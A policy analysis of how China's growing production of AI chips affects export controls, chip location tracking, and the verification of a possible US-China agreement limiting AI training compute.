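For Washington, Chinese production weakens excludability, the ability to deny particular users access to chips, more than any other property that makes compute governable. The US government can stop Nvidia from supplying a Chinese company, but it can't stop Huawei from doing so. Beijing can still deny Huawei's Ascend chips to any buyer. If Huawei starts exporting in volume, a buyer that one government turns away may be able to get chips from the other country.

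A single chip's performance is easy to quantify, because anyone who has an Ascend can test its speed. But the choice of unit matters. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would require monitoring of any cluster with more arithmetic speed or more memory than 16 H100s. A cluster of Huawei's 950PRs would exceed the memory limit with 11 chips but would need 32 to exceed the speed limit, because Huawei's chips have a lot of memory for their speed. The number of chips is much harder to establish, as the gap between rival estimates of China's wafer production shows.

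As Chinese supply grows, the world has two concentrated supply chains for AI chips, and no government has authority over both. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of supply-chain chokepoints, measures concentration by adding up the squares of companies' percentage market shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000. Advanced packaging scores 8,100, with TSMC at about 90% of the market, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) scores 4,174. China's own chain is at least as concentrated. SMIC makes nearly all of China's 7 nm-class chips, which puts that step close to 10,000. If XMC makes a tenth as much HBM as CXMT, as Epoch AI assumes, Chinese HBM scores about 8,300.

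### Three uses that need different amounts of information

Governments can use hardware to deny or delay access to computing power, to monitor its use and set conditions on it, or to verify compliance with an international agreement. Chinese chip production affects these three aims very differently.

Denying China computing power can succeed even if the denial is incomplete. Controls on equipment and chip sales have left Huawei producing less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia, which may satisfy a government that mainly wants to stay ahead. Attaching conditions to a chip requires legal authority over it. Verifying an agreement requires counting all chips, including those that neither side sold to the other.

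Even if China's share of AI chip production looks trivial in a race to build AI, it can be very large by the standards of a treaty. Huawei's estimated output for 2026 is 880,000 H100-equivalents, which is 88 times the size of the smallest data centre that satellites can reliably find and 55,000 times the monitoring limit in the draft treaty.

### Watching the chips that Washington can regulate

The simplest way to track computing power is to make companies report it. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the US government the location and computing power of their largest clusters. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Sastry and colleagues expected reporting to work well because most data centres able to train large models belong to a few cloud companies, mainly Amazon, Microsoft and Google, but they were describing data centres outside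 China.

The Chip Security Act, one of the three chip bills in the pending defence package, would add checks on where exported chips end up. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March. That version would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sent abroad, so that officials could tell whether they had been diverted. Commerce could choose periodic audits, a location signal from the chip or another method. Negotiators working on the package may have changed this wording.

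Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that "periodic" audits need not be random. An owner who knows the date can move chips in or out beforehand. This is a good objection, and Commerce could address it by including unannounced visits in its rules.

A location signal works by timing. A trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key stored in its hardware. No signal travels faster than light, so:

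greatest possible distance = speed of light × round-trip time / 2

If a chip's reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the server sends its request, the chip is within 1,500 km of the server. The chip's owner can delay the reply to make the chip look further away, but can't make it look closer. Using several servers in different places narrows down the location. The method is too imprecise to identify a building, but it can often show that a chip is still in the region where it should be.

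The secret key is the weak point, because a smuggler who extracts it can install it in another device at the approved site, and that device will then respond as if it were the missing chip. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) thought that chips secure enough to resist a capable state were at least two years away.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", but Nvidia may privately disagree. Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him they could track the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia never put this in writing and did not respond to requests for comment. Foster has an interest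 in tracking being feasible, but his account is believable because the H100 already contains the kind of private key that tracking needs. Catching ordinary smugglers is also much easier than resisting a state's best engineers.

None of this applies to Ascend chips that SMIC makes and Chinese companies install in China. The act could help find smuggled Nvidia chips and check on those that Chinese companies rent abroad. It will become less useful as Chinese developers move to Huawei's hardware, and it may encourage that move. Chinese officials already had doubts about the H20's security, and a chip that reports its location to an American server would give them a better reason to reject it.

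### How to count Chinese chips

An agreement that limited AI development would have to cover Huawei's chips as well as Nvidia's. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the factory onwards rather than searching for secret data centres, because developers can spread one training run over many ordinary-looking buildings. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced AI chips. Scher and Thiergart also expect that tracking essential machines, such as EUV scanners, would make secret chip production infeasible for years.

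SMIC has no EUV scanners, so an agreement that tracked only those machines would miss its entire output. Scher and Thiergart warned that their approach depended on no alternative way of making chips becoming viable. Koopmanschap and Barten base their argument on a similar list of TSMC, ASML and the three large HBM makers. They consider secret factories for frontier AI chips infeasible today because such plants are so large and complex. That is probably true in China too, where SMIC's sites are well known, but it is hard to find out how much a known factory makes.

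**Tool deliveries** give an upper limit on production. Exporters know how many scanners they have shipped, but the number of wafers per scanner varies widely. Under the earlier assumptions, 25 immersion scanners could support from 14,000 to 68,000 7 nm-class wafers a month, or none if they printed only older chips.

Equipment controls would make this method worse. Under the MATCH Act, ASML and Tokyo Electron would have no new deliveries to record and no engineers on site. Chinese-made scanners leave no foreign sales records. Washington would give up information in exchange for slower growth in Chinese capacity, which may be a good trade if it plans to rely on denying China technology, but a poor one if it expects to negotiate.

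Records of imported materials might fill part of the gap. China uses more imported light-sensitive coating as the number of exposures rises, so suppliers' records could provide an independent check on total scanner activity. However, they would not separate AI chips from memory or older logic chips, and stockpiling would distort them.

**Satellite images** can show new buildings and power lines, and Scher and Thiergart think governments could use them this way within a year. But the images can't show what a factory makes. Advanced wafers are a small part of SMIC's production, and the company could move a scanner from an old line to a new one without any change visible from above. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) classes satellite images as a supplement to stronger methods.

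**Production records** are more precise if companies report honestly. Inspectors could compare the number of wafers SMIC started, dies it shipped, memory stacks CXMT made and accelerators packaging companies finished. These numbers must fit together because each accelerator model uses a fixed number of dies and stacks. To hide production, several companies would have to falsify their records consistently.

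A chipmaker could cheat more easily by underreporting its yield. Suppose SMIC makes 20,000 wafers a month, all for the Ascend 950, and reports that 25% of dies work when the real figure is 35%. About 14 good dies per wafer would be missing from the records. Over a year, that would be enough for 1.7 million accelerators before packaging losses, or about 870,000 H100-equivalents, nearly as much as Huawei's estimated output for 2026. Inspectors would therefore have to count and test the scrapped dies as well as the shipments.

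**Inspection** on site could settle these questions. Inspectors could install cameras, give every finished accelerator an identity number and follow it to its data centre. Baker and colleagues suggest checking random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction. If a fraction *f* of the declared chips has gone missing, a sample of *n* will reveal at least one gap with this probability:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

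If 1% of declared chips are missing, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them, even if millions are declared. But sampling can't detect chips that were never declared, so inspectors would also have to be present where the chips are made.

Packaging plants may be the best place to count accelerators, because every accelerator passes through one and most faulty dies have been removed by then. But China has several large packaging companies, and they also handle huge numbers of ordinary chips. An inspector at SMIC would see fewer finished products but would be less likely to miss an entire production line.

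Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight compute governance proposals and found that six would track chip production, but only three include inspections of the plants that make the chips. China would also have to declare the accelerators it already has. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made about 2.4 million Ascend chips from late 2024 to the end of 2026, and nobody outside China has a list of where they are.

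### What a disagreement over 25,000 wafers would hide

The low and high estimates of China's advanced production differ by about 25,000 wafers a month. Suppose two governments disagreed by that much about real output. That is 300,000 wafers a year, and at the yields assumed earlier each makes 25 two-die accelerators with half the speed of an H100:

300,000 × 25 × 0.5 ≈ 3.8 million H100-equivalents a year

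This is more than four times Huawei's estimated output for 2026. It is an upper limit because it assumes that every wafer goes to AI, every package works and memory is unlimited. The table relaxes those assumptions.

| Assumption about the disputed 25,000 wafers a month | Accelerators a year | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| All go to AI, with no packaging losses | 7.5 million | 3.8 million |
| All go to AI, and one package in five fails | 6 million | 3 million |
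| A fifth go to AI, and one package in five fails | 1.2 million | 600,000 |
| All need Chinese HBM, at Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 | 240,000 | 120,000 |

Memory records could therefore reduce the uncertainty more than better wafer estimates would, at least for accelerators with HBM. They would help much less with the 950PR, because CXMT makes so much phone-type memory that inspectors could hardly notice Huawei's share.

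Even a small error in accounting for wafers could matter. If each wafer yields ten H100-equivalents after packaging, a hidden cluster of 100,000 would need 10,000 wafers, or half a month's production at 20,000 a month. To rule this out, inspectors would have to account for about 96% of a year's wafers. A generous limit on training runs would be much easier to verify than a strict one. Running at 40% of its peak speed, the cluster would pass the draft treaty's limit for a single training run, 10²⁴ operations, in seven hours, but it would need nearly ten months to reach 10²⁷, the highest limit in the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare.

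*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that a government could cheat by doing forbidden research on small secret clusters, then using its large declared ones for the heavy training. In that case, inspectors would also have to check what the declared chips were doing.

An agreement on AI compute is difficult to verify when the United States and China don't trust each other's hardware. Baker and colleagues describe security features inside chips that could record what software has run, but an American inspector would have to rely on a chip that Huawei designed and SMIC made. Chinese inspectors would have the same problem with Nvidia chips. Jointly approved devices outside the chip, which record network traffic or power use, partly avoid this problem and can be added to existing data centres, but engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of them. Whistleblower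 programmes and interviews need less preparation, but their value depends on whether people in the inspected country feel safe enough to talk.

### Can controls buy enough time?

Some people conclude that the United States should tighten controls as quickly as it can. They argue that AI is advancing faster than the means to govern it, so each year that China lacks chips is another year to make AI safer or prepare an agreement from a position of strength.

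The hardware forecasts partly support them. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030. If Chinese memory production grows very quickly, Huawei's output could rise more than tenfold between 2028 and 2030. An agreement reached in 2028 would then require counting far fewer new Chinese chips each year than one reached in 2030.

Verification technology could take most of that time to develop and install. Scher and Thiergart estimate that a tamper-proof enclosure with its own security processor would take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and fit to existing chips. If governments began in early 2027, the devices would be ready between early 2029 and early 2030. By comparison, the AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell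 Chip Sales to China*).

Export controls, however, delay only China. American companies keep building larger clusters, so the controls help much less with the dangers of advanced AI in general than with the risk of China taking the lead. The delay also becomes less useful each year, because better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given ability. The argument for controls is therefore strongest when governments use the delay to build verification tools rather than treating it as the whole policy.

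### Does growing supply make an agreement necessary?

A different conclusion is that Washington will have to negotiate because it can no longer decide alone how much computing power China gets. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that the United States might not need an agreement while strong chip controls and good security around its models preserve its lead. In that case, it could govern the most advanced AI through its own laws.

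That condition is already weakening. A tenth of Huawei's AI chip output for 2026, assembled in one place and running at 40% of its peak speed, could perform 10²⁷ operations in about 11 months. Huawei's weak software makes this harder in practice, but export controls can no longer guarantee that Chinese developers will stay below even the most generous limit. Any worldwide cap on training would need China's consent, although the United States can still try to keep China behind without that consent.

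A necessary agreement may still be unlikely. In July 2026 Beijing denounced the plan to put the three chip bills in the defence package (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). The draft treaty would also depend heavily on goodwill. Its executive council would begin with two members, the United States and China. The council approves challenge inspections and decides by consensus, which seems to let either country block an inspection of its own factories.

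Washington may be able to trade the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that Chinese officials have asked for in return for inspectors at SMIC, CXMT and the packaging plants. The deal would increase China's computing power but let inspectors see more of it. The offer would become less valuable to China as CXMT got better at making HBM.

### Could Beijing govern its own chips?

Some of the same features could make China's chip supply hard for Washington to control but easy for Beijing. Chinese authorities already ration SMIC's advanced capacity and license imports of Nvidia's chips. They could also require SMIC to register every accelerator die, or data centres to report large training runs, without first persuading the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan.

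This is convincing as a claim about what Beijing could do. So far, though, Beijing has mostly used its powers to increase production and reduce dependence on foreign suppliers, and it would need a reason to use them for restraint. Its control is also incomplete, as the trade in smuggled HBM shows, and the supply chain may become less concentrated as Hua Hong, Huawei's partners and smaller memory makers expand.

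For the United States, the larger problem is that a government able to allocate every chip can also allocate some of them secretly. Chinese regulation could stop a reckless company or criminal group from training a dangerous model, which would be valuable with or without a treaty, but it would not show that the state was keeping its own promises. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. China would have just as much reason to doubt American declarations about Nvidia's chips.

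A Chinese registry could still make later inspections easier. If Beijing started one in 2027 for its own purposes, chipmakers, data centres and power companies would build up matching records over several years. Officials would find it harder to falsify those records than a list drawn up just before foreign inspectors arrived.
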